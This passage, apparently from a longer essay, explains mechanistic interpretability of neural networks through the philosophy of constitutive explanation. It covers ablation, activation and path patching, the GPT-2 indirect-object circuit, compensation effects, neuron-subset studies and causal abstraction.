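The four results are sufficient but not necessary for being a component, because some components can't produce them. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may make no measurable difference. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that connects the pedals, and without it pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But the bracket doesn't respond to pedalling as the spindle does, and stimulating it can't drive the bicycle forward. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component, since the mechanism depends on its staying the same. A neural network's weights are much like the bracket. They stay fixed while the network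 runs, so recording what changes will pick out activations and never weights.

### Does the new criterion still mark off components?

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the revision abandons both of the original aims. Craver wanted constitutive relevance to be distinct from causation. Under the new account, the phenomenon is the relation between an input and an output, and finding its components means finding causes between them. Touching the worm changes the input, but changing the phenomenon itself would take something like rewiring the worm's brain, which the new criterion doesn't require. Constitutive explanation then becomes a kind of causal explanation, for which researchers already have well-tested methods.

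The other aim was to separate components from everything else. The new conditions are only sufficient, so something that fails them may still be a component, and Craver can no longer use them to exclude blood flow. Baumgartner and Casini note that this is awkward for philosophers who use the criterion to settle whether an external device is part of its user's thinking, because it could show that the device is a part but never that it isn't.

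The loss of a boundary seems much more serious for research on neural networks than the reduction to causation. A researcher who finds that a neuron mediates between a plural subject and a plural verb has learned something useful, whether or not philosophers call the relation causal. But the claim that 200 neurons account for a behaviour is also a claim about the hundreds of thousands left out, and the new criterion gives no way to support the second claim.

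Baumgartner and Casini also doubt that the four results are always sufficient. If being "between" only means lying somewhere on a causal path, one bottom-up experiment and one top-down experiment are enough, and the matching condition is unnecessary. If it means that influence passes from input to output through the part, all four results can hold even when no influence ever does. In their counterexample, the part's behaviour depends on which of three states the background is in, and a second route connects the input to the output without going through the part.

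| Background | Does the input affect the part? | Does the part affect the output? | Experiment that gives the required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the part is already on | Yes | Inhibiting the part |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating the part |
| 3 | Yes | No, the output depends on the other route | Recording from the part |

A researcher who happens to run each experiment in a different background will get all the required results, with matching values, even though the input does not affect the output through the part in any background. The researcher can avoid this error by keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route, and checking whether the input still makes a difference. The same problem can arise in a language model, where the background includes the rest of the text. A neuron might respond to plural subjects in some sentences and influence the verb only in others, so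 it is safer to run all the experiments on the same sentences.

The bicycle bracket raises another difficulty. Pedalling doesn't affect it, so it isn't causally between the pedalling and the motion in any ordinary sense. Baumgartner and Casini ask why gravity and a moderate temperature aren't components too, if Craver and colleagues count the bracket as one because the motion depends on it. The new criterion doesn't support the natural answer, that the bracket is part of the bicycle, because it no longer includes parthood as a separate condition and defines the phenomenon without referring to a whole object.

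Their own alternative, the No De-Coupling theory, turns the original objection into a definition. Nobody can change a whole without changing some of its components, so they define components by this connection. A part is a component if it belongs to a set of parts such that anything that causes a change in the whole also causes a change in at least one member of the set. The set must contain nothing superfluous, and the connection must hold however many further causes researchers consider. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different sets, and the bracket doesn't. The theory draws a boundary, but researchers can only support it inductively, by repeatedly failing to break the connection. They also have to choose the variables that describe the parts first.

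### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Such experiments are hard to evaluate on a brain because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that engineers fully understand. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate every transistor's state and every wire's voltage.

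The simulated chip started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which Jonas and Kording treated as three behaviours of an organism. They then damaged every transistor, one at a time, by forcing its input high so that it stayed on permanently, rather than by deleting it. For each game, they checked whether the damaged chip still drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to draw a frame | Number of transistors |
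|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No part of the chip's design is specific to a game, and each game is a different sequence of instructions for the same parts. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers, which are small stores of data. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding about the 186 transistors in the third row "grossly misleading". Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from it that the chip has some parts for *Donkey Kong* and others for *Space Invaders*.

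The lesions didn't reveal the design partly because the behaviour was too broad. Drawing the first frame takes many different operations, so a broken adder and a broken instruction decoder can produce the same result, a blank screen. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. The 1,565 harmless lesions are also hard to interpret. Some of those transistors may matter only for instructions the games didn't use while starting up, and others may do no harm when stuck on because they would have been on at the important moments anyway.

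Single transistors were also too small a unit to match the chip's design. Adding two numbers takes a group of connected transistors. A list of transistors that are individually necessary for *Pitfall* doesn't show which ones work together, or where an adder ends and a register begins. Jonas and Kording considered larger lesions too, such as knocking out an entire graphics chip. They expected this to show roughly where some functions are located, but they didn't think knowing the location would amount to understanding.

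Recording from the undamaged chip didn't solve the problem. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, much as a neuron in the visual system might respond to light. Jonas and Kording show five of these and note that none is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect the pattern reflects differences between stages of the game.

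Craver could fairly object that nobody ran matched experiments on the chip. A transistor that normally switches on and off behaves differently when it is stuck on, as the worm's neuron does under steady stimulation. The study also didn't test whether activating a transistor would produce the behaviour. Better matching would probably have removed some misleading results. But even perfect experiments on single transistors would only sort them into components and non-components, while engineers explain the chip by larger parts such as adders, registers and decoders.

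### Testing a part and proposing one

Jonas and Kording remark that a hypothesis about the chip's structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone had a way to come up with the right one. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. Suppose an engineer proposes that a certain group of transistors adds two binary digits. We can set both inputs to 1 and check that the group outputs a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. We can then force the carry to 0 and check whether the final result is wrong in the way the proposal predicts. Interventions test such proposals very well, but the engineer has to think of the group first. The chip's 3,510 transistors can be grouped in 2³⁵¹⁰ ways, a number more than a thousand digits long, so nobody could find the adders by testing every group.

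The experiments may not settle the choice of grain, even when a proposed part passes them. In the first exclusive-or network, two neurons give the output h₁ − 2h₂. If A changes from 0 to 1 while B stays at 0, h₁ goes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. Holding h₁ at 0 during this change keeps the output at 0. Setting h₁ to 1 while both inputs are 0 gives an output of 1. The values match, so h₁ meets all four conditions for a component for this change of input.

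The two neurons can also be treated as one part with the state (h₁, h₂). The same change of input changes its state from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Holding it at (0, 0) keeps the output at 0, and setting it to (1, 0) while both inputs are 0 gives an output of 1, so the pair also meets all four conditions. This would not trouble Craver and colleagues, since their explanation of the worm's reflex includes muscles, networks of neurons, single neurons and ions. But anyone deciding whether to describe the network with one part or two needs another reason to choose.

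## Ablation and patching as tests of a network's parts

Experiments on a neural network avoid many of the practical problems of experiments on a worm. A researcher can run the same text through a model twice, set any neuron to an exact value on the second run, and compare the outputs. This intervention is called an ablation when its aim is to remove the neuron's contribution. The researcher still has to choose the value, and that choice determines which counterfactual the experiment tests.

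### What to write in place of an activation

Imagine a neuron with an activation of 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. A later step subtracts 11, and the model chooses the plural verb if the result is positive. For "The parents" the result is 12 − 11 = 1, so the model chooses "are". Ablating the neuron can change the result in several ways:

| Intervention | Activation | Result | What would the model do if the neuron ... |
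|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −11 | contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | 11 | 0 | made its average contribution, whatever the sentence? |
| Resampling, from a singular sentence | 10 | −1 | behaved as it does for that other sentence? |
| Resampling, from another plural sentence | 12 | 1 | behaved as it does for that other sentence? |

Now suppose the neuron had an activation of 12 for every sentence. Zero ablation would still change the result from 1 to −11, although the neuron would carry no information about the subject. Mean ablation and resampling would change nothing.

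Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a model rely on a part's average activation as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which requires choosing inputs to average over. The average may be a value the part never takes, like the 11 in the table, in which case the experiment fails the matching condition that Craver and colleagues added to their criterion. Resampling one part always gives it a value from an ordinary run, though that value may never occur together with the activations around it.

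Activation patching also copies a value from another run, but the researcher picks the other input on purpose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Patching therefore tests whether changing this one part is enough to make the model respond as it would to the other input.

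A patched head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these routes. To measure the direct effect of a head on the output, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a contrasting one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with this head set to its value from the contrasting sentence and every other head held at its original value.
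3. Save the final state of the residual stream from that run, compute the output from it, and compare this with the original output.

Because the outputs of the other heads are held fixed, any change must have reached the network's output without passing through them. MLP outputs can still change, so routes through MLPs count as direct. The procedure measures how the output would change if only the chosen route carried the information from the contrasting sentence. It can also measure the effect of one head on the queries, keys or values of another.

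### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of parts is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when we ablate the whole set and leave the rest of the network running. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when we ablate everything else. Arora and colleagues tested sufficiency by holding all but about 200 neurons at their average activations. Both properties depend on the kind of ablation and how much loss of performance counts as failure.

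Testing parts one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose two parts have activations *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and the output is *a* + *b* − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). Setting either activation to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0.

| Ablated to zero | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

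Either *a* or *b* is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary, but at least one of them must be present. A researcher who ablated one part at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant. One who tested for sufficiency might find *a*, get a perfect score and never look for *b*.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the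 Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably on a stricter measure.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards any that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. This is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense. They match it to 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first appearance |
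| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
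| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. For the contrasting input they used the same kind of sentence with three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition. They also took their averages for mean ablation from such sentences. Averages from the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, because it is true of all of them. (The choice can affect the result: Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, warn that different contrasts can produce different circuits for one task.)

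Wang and colleagues used path patching to find three heads in the late layers that directly raised the logit difference. They then traced which heads affected the queries of those three, and continued back towards the input. They used these interventions to decide which heads belonged to the circuit, except for the backup heads, which showed up only after an ablation.

The researchers needed other evidence to name the classes. The three late heads gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the matrices that determine a head's output, and checked which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. This calculation doesn't involve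 ablation, patching or the task. It shows that the heads can copy names, as the first condition of Cummins's definition requires.

A head can clearly belong to the circuit while its role remains doubtful. Induction heads got their name from earlier research, in which they continued repeated text by copying what had followed a word the last time it appeared. But in this circuit, their output gives later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the heads do this, and they also omitted some checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time. They selected the eight backup heads using an arbitrary threshold, and only four of them closely resemble name movers, while another mostly copies "John".

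When the researchers held every attention head outside the circuit at its average, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a measure of the circuit's faithfulness. They left the MLPs intact, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. A smaller circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads among others, was more faithful. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.1, compared to 0.46 for the larger circuit. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore favour one that omits heads the model uses.

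Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness for this reason. They remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and check that the two still perform similarly. In the example with *a* and *b*, the circuit {*a*} fails, because without *a* the circuit outputs 0 and the whole network outputs 1. The 26 heads passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference.

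### When later layers compensate

Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, some of which had contributed little before, made up for most of the loss. Ordinary ablation would therefore suggest that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching found them because it kept the other heads from reacting.

Ablating a part of a network has both a direct and a total effect on the output. The direct effect is the change in the output when everything else keeps its original value, and the total effect also includes the response of later parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts. For most layers, the total effect was smaller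 than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later computation.

Ablating an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the correct answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there contributed 10 points directly, ablating it would lower the score by only about 3.

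Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break parts of a network and so reward robustness.

Some compensation may come from layers correcting each other rather than from backups. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines seven families of models in ordinary runs, with nothing ablated. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one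 layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Removing a layer would therefore also remove the correction, making the layer look less important than it is. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, however, because the GPT-2 family is one of the two without this pattern.

### Can patching a direction mislead?

Compensation makes important parts look unimportant. Patching can also make the wrong part look important, particularly when the part is a direction in activation space. To patch from input A into input B along a direction *v* of length 1, a researcher changes the activation to

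act_B + (p_A − p_B)*v*

where p_A and p_B are the readings along *v* for the two inputs. The activation keeps its original value in every perpendicular direction.

Makelov and colleagues showed how patching along a single direction can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but affects nothing, and the second could change the output but is 0 for both. Patching the whole activation from A into B therefore has no effect. But suppose we patch only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The values of A and B along *v* differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, which neither input could cause in an ordinary run. The patch has created a route that the network wasn't using, which makes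 it look as though the diagonal carries the difference between A and B.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small on the name task. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect on the output. It produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, which they also used to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream. Further experiments confirmed that the model uses that direction.

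Wu and colleagues dispute the claim that the MLP case involves a dormant route. In the diagonal example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output from 0 to −1, so one could say that the network has two active directions whose effects, 1 and −1, always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but consider it implausible that MLP layers would be full of real representations that cancel exactly.

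Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole state. For example, if one part has an effect of 1 and the remainder has an effect of −1, the whole has an effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output back, so a large effect doesn't show that the part isolates the relevant information better. They tested a small Qwen model on movie reviews. In the last state before the output, patching one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state.

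Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect and changed nothing else, the excess largely disappeared in tests on fourteen models. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is therefore a useful check, but passing it doesn't prove that the network uses the direction.

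### Twelve neurons and 4,096 subsets

Neurons don't have to be learned, so using a group of them avoids the problem of trained directions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz asks how much of such a group is needed and whether other neurons could do the same.

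His first study shows that a group of neurons can pass several standard tests and still carry no information about the question. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with strong effects under zero ablation and measured the margin, which is the correct option's logit minus the other option's. The figures below are medians.

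| Intervention | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation of the 12 neurons | 27% |
| Zero ablation of 12 random neurons | About 0% |
| Mean ablation of the 12 neurons | About 0% |
| Resampling the 12 neurons from other capital questions | About 0% |

The group also worked on rephrased questions and on ten new ones, and the effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly. But the neurons' activations hardly changed between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, as it did with the imaginary neuron whose activation was always 12. Resampling revealed this, but the comparison with random neurons couldn't have.

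The second study used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. The intermediate answer, here Simba, is called the bridge. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions, tested three models and kept the questions that each could answer. He then patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the bridge above the correct answer. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

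A group of 12 neurons has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. He looked for the smallest subset that flips each answer, and for subsets that share no neurons.

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Answers that disjoint subsets can each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
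| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

A few of the neurons are therefore often enough to change the answer while the rest of the model runs normally, and sometimes there are several ways to choose them. This doesn't show that these neurons could answer the question by themselves.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 answers with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but arithmetic makes the pattern unsurprising. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If flipping the answer takes two neurons, six disjoint pairs can each do it. If it takes seven, any two subsets that flip it must share at least two neurons. The real effects were also roughly additive, so whether a set of neurons looks unique depends partly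 on how close the model was to changing its answer.

These 12 neurons were more specific to their question than those in the first study, with far weaker effects on other two-step questions. But patching in their activations from a different two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85% to 92%. Part of the effect is therefore a disruption of the correct answer that occurs even without the right bridge, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

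The study is small, with one author, models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and no more than 11 two-step questions per model. Yavuz intervened only at the last word of the prompt and selected neurons mainly for their individual effects, so he may have missed some that matter only in combination. He identified the disjoint subsets from the margin and didn't check them by letting the model write out an answer. He also didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons. His first study is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a group of neurons must hold the relevant information if it beats random neurons. How often disjoint subsets occur in large models is unknown.

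### From an effect to a function

An effect of ablation or patching shows that the output depends on a part's activation, under that intervention and for the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the part is the only one doing the computation. Joshi and colleagues make this point about circuits in general, and Yavuz's disjoint subsets are a concrete case. The effect also doesn't show what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, with an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird soon sings normally again. The sudden effect came from disturbing other circuits downstream, so it was poor evidence that the region produces the song.

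Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and deriving predictions that don't follow from a rival account. Wang and colleagues did this for the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". The heads could be passing on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. In an ordinary sentence both signals point to the same word, so ablation can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore patched in the heads' outputs from sentences altered to change one signal or both.

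| Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Random name | Original | 2.45 |
| Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more, because reversing it was enough to make the model prefer "John". The logit difference barely changed when the start of the sentence was lengthened and the distance between the two appearances of "John" stayed the same. This suggests that the position signal is about relative position.

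This result is much better evidence of a function than a drop in performance, because it shows what information the heads send and how the name movers respond to it. But the researchers patched all four heads together, so the result doesn't show how the two signals are divided among them. The account has two variables, name and position, while the four heads have many activations each. A full test of the account would require specifying which states of those heads count as which values of each variable.

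## Causal abstraction as a bridge between function and cause

The theory of causal abstraction provides such a test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Nobody can understand a network from its arithmetic alone, so researchers describe it with a simpler algorithm. The theory gives the conditions under which that algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

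Causal abstraction combines two ways of choosing parts, by function and by cause. Geiger and colleagues write a functional analysis as an algorithm with variables. They count the algorithm as an accurate description of the network only if changing a variable has the same effect as changing whatever corresponds to it in the network.

### Two routes to the same result

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function with a fixed value and leave the other functions unchanged. An algorithm for verb agreement is a causal model with a few variables, and a network is one with a variable for every activation, so the same definitions apply to both.

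Suppose we have decided which states of the network count as which values of the algorithm's variables. The function that records this decision is the alignment map. There are then two ways to find out what an intervention does:

- intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables
- translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, and run the algorithm

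The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes give the same result for every intervention that has a translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both don't. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and a last step that compares them. Suppose a network receives the four objects as ones and zeros, x₁ to x₄, and has these neurons in its first layer:

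h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Later neurons check whether h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. The variable "first pair matches" corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together. It is true when both are 0 and false when either one is 1. Neither neuron is enough alone. For example, h₁ is 0 when the pair matches, but also when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1.

### Swapping a sum

Most tests of an algorithm use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. The researcher copies the activation at some site from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. The researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm, whose output serves as the prediction for the network's output.

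For example, a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, could add *a* and *b* first and then *c*, or *b* and *c* first and then *a*. We suspect that some site in the network holds the intermediate sum, but we don't know which sum it is. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 1, 1).

If the site holds *a* + *b*, the swap replaces its value with the source's, 4 + 1 = 5. The network then adds the base's *c*, which is 3, and outputs 8. If the site holds *b* + *c*, the swap puts in the source's 1 + 1 = 2, and the network adds the base's *a*, which is 1, and outputs 3.

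| The site holds | Value from the source | Rest of the sum, from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 2 + 3 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| *a* + *c* | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| *b* + *c* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 6 | nothing | 6 |
| Nothing the network uses | none | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

The last two rows agree only because both inputs happen to add up to 6. With (4, 1, 2) as the source, the predictions would be 7 and 6.

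A single correct prediction could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. With only two possible outputs, guessing would score about 50%.

Like resampling, these experiments insert values from real runs. They are a stricter test than ordinary ablation because the algorithm predicts a particular output for every swap, whereas the claim that a part matters predicts only that removing it will harm performance.

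### Several true algorithms for one network

Suppose the swaps show that the site holds *a* + *b*. Calling this sum *P*, we have an algorithm with two steps, P = a + b and output = P + c. But it isn't the only true one. Geiger and colleagues show that moving to a coarser algorithm always comes down to three operations, and each of them works here:

- **Dropping a variable.** Without *P*, the algorithm has one step, output = a + b + c.
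- **Merging variables.** We can treat *a* and *b* as a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers, such as (4, 1).
- **Merging values.** We can ignore the amounts and record only whether each number is odd or even. *P* is even if *a* and *b* are both odd or both even, and the output follows from *P* and *c* in the same way.

The odd-and-even algorithm passes the test above. The swap sets *P* to 5, which is odd, and the base's *c* is also odd, so the algorithm predicts an even output. The network outputs 8, which is even. All these algorithms are compatible abstractions of the same network.

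Some coarse descriptions fail. Suppose we label numbers below 5 small and the rest large, and look for an algorithm that uses only these labels. Two small numbers can have a small sum (2 + 2) or a large one (4 + 4), so no rule computes the label of *P* from the labels of *a* and *b*.

Causal abstraction rules out some grains but permits several others, and it doesn't determine which of those to use. At the coarsest grain, an algorithm with only an input and an output is an abstraction of every network with the right behaviour, but it doesn't describe how any of those networks work internally.

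Accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose a model handles every plural subject correctly except "alumni", which it treats as singular. An algorithm that checks for a plural subject and picks the matching verb will fail a few interchange interventions, while a longer algorithm with an exception for "alumni" will pass them all. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler, less accurate algorithm may explain more. It also lets us say that the model misrepresents "alumni" as singular, because what the variable is supposed to track differs from what the network does. Under the longer algorithm, the model makes no mistake about the subject. The simpler algorithm therefore offers another way to make sense of malfunction, besides appealing to training history.

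### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

The site in the addition example held one number. A trained network is more likely to spread the sum over several neurons and mix it with other things. Suppose two neurons have the activations

n₁ = 0.6P − 0.8c and n₂ = 0.8P + 0.6c

and later layers compute −0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂, which always equals P + c. For the base, *P* and *c* are both 3. For the source, *P* is 5 and *c* is 1. Swapping either neuron gives an output that none of the hypotheses predicts.

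| What the researcher swaps | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| The first neuron | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.44 |
| The second neuron | −0.6 | 4.6 | 6.56 |
| The reading along (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 5.8 | 8 |

The sum can still be recovered, because 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ equals *P*. If we rotate the axes so that one points along (0.6, 0.8), the first new coordinate is *P* and the second is *c*. Swapping the first new coordinate and rotating back gives 8, as predicted. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. The rotation doesn't make the description coarser, since we can undo it.

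With thousands of neurons nobody could guess the rotation, so distributed alignment search learns it. The method works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many of the rotated coordinates each variable will have.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate the activations of that layer, swap the coordinates that belong to one of the variables, rotate back, and let the network finish.
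3. Compare its output with the output of the algorithm after the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, without changing the network, and repeat with other inputs.
5. Measure interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in the search.

Geiger and others applied this method to a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. They could not match the algorithm's variables to separate sets of neurons, but they could find the variables by rotating a layer's activations.

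The search adjusts the rotation until the network behaves as the algorithm predicts, so the result depends on how much freedom the map has, and a rotation has relatively little. If the only activations at a site are n₁ and n₂, no rotation can recover *b* + *c* from them, because the two neurons encode *b* only as part of *P*.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps that can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

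1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all possible texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some set of activations would make the network give that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. There must be a neuron for each variable, in layers that respect the order of the steps, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
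5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also tried 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. But the assumption fails if, for example, a layer holds only *a* + *b* and *c*, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) then produce the same activations. The theorem doesn't apply to such a network. The third assumption may fail for models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

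The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first stage covers runs without interventions on the layer. These runs produce at most countably many activation vectors. There are more real numbers than that, so the map can give every vector new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole vector. By the second assumption, each coordinate then also identifies the input. Since the input determines every variable's value, any coordinate can stand for any variable.

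The second stage handles swaps, which take one coordinate from the source and the rest from the base. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activation vector it represents. The algorithm determines what the output should be after the swap. By the third assumption, some vector produces that output, so we let the mixture represent that vector. The network computes smoothly enough that many vectors always qualify, so each mixture can have its own.

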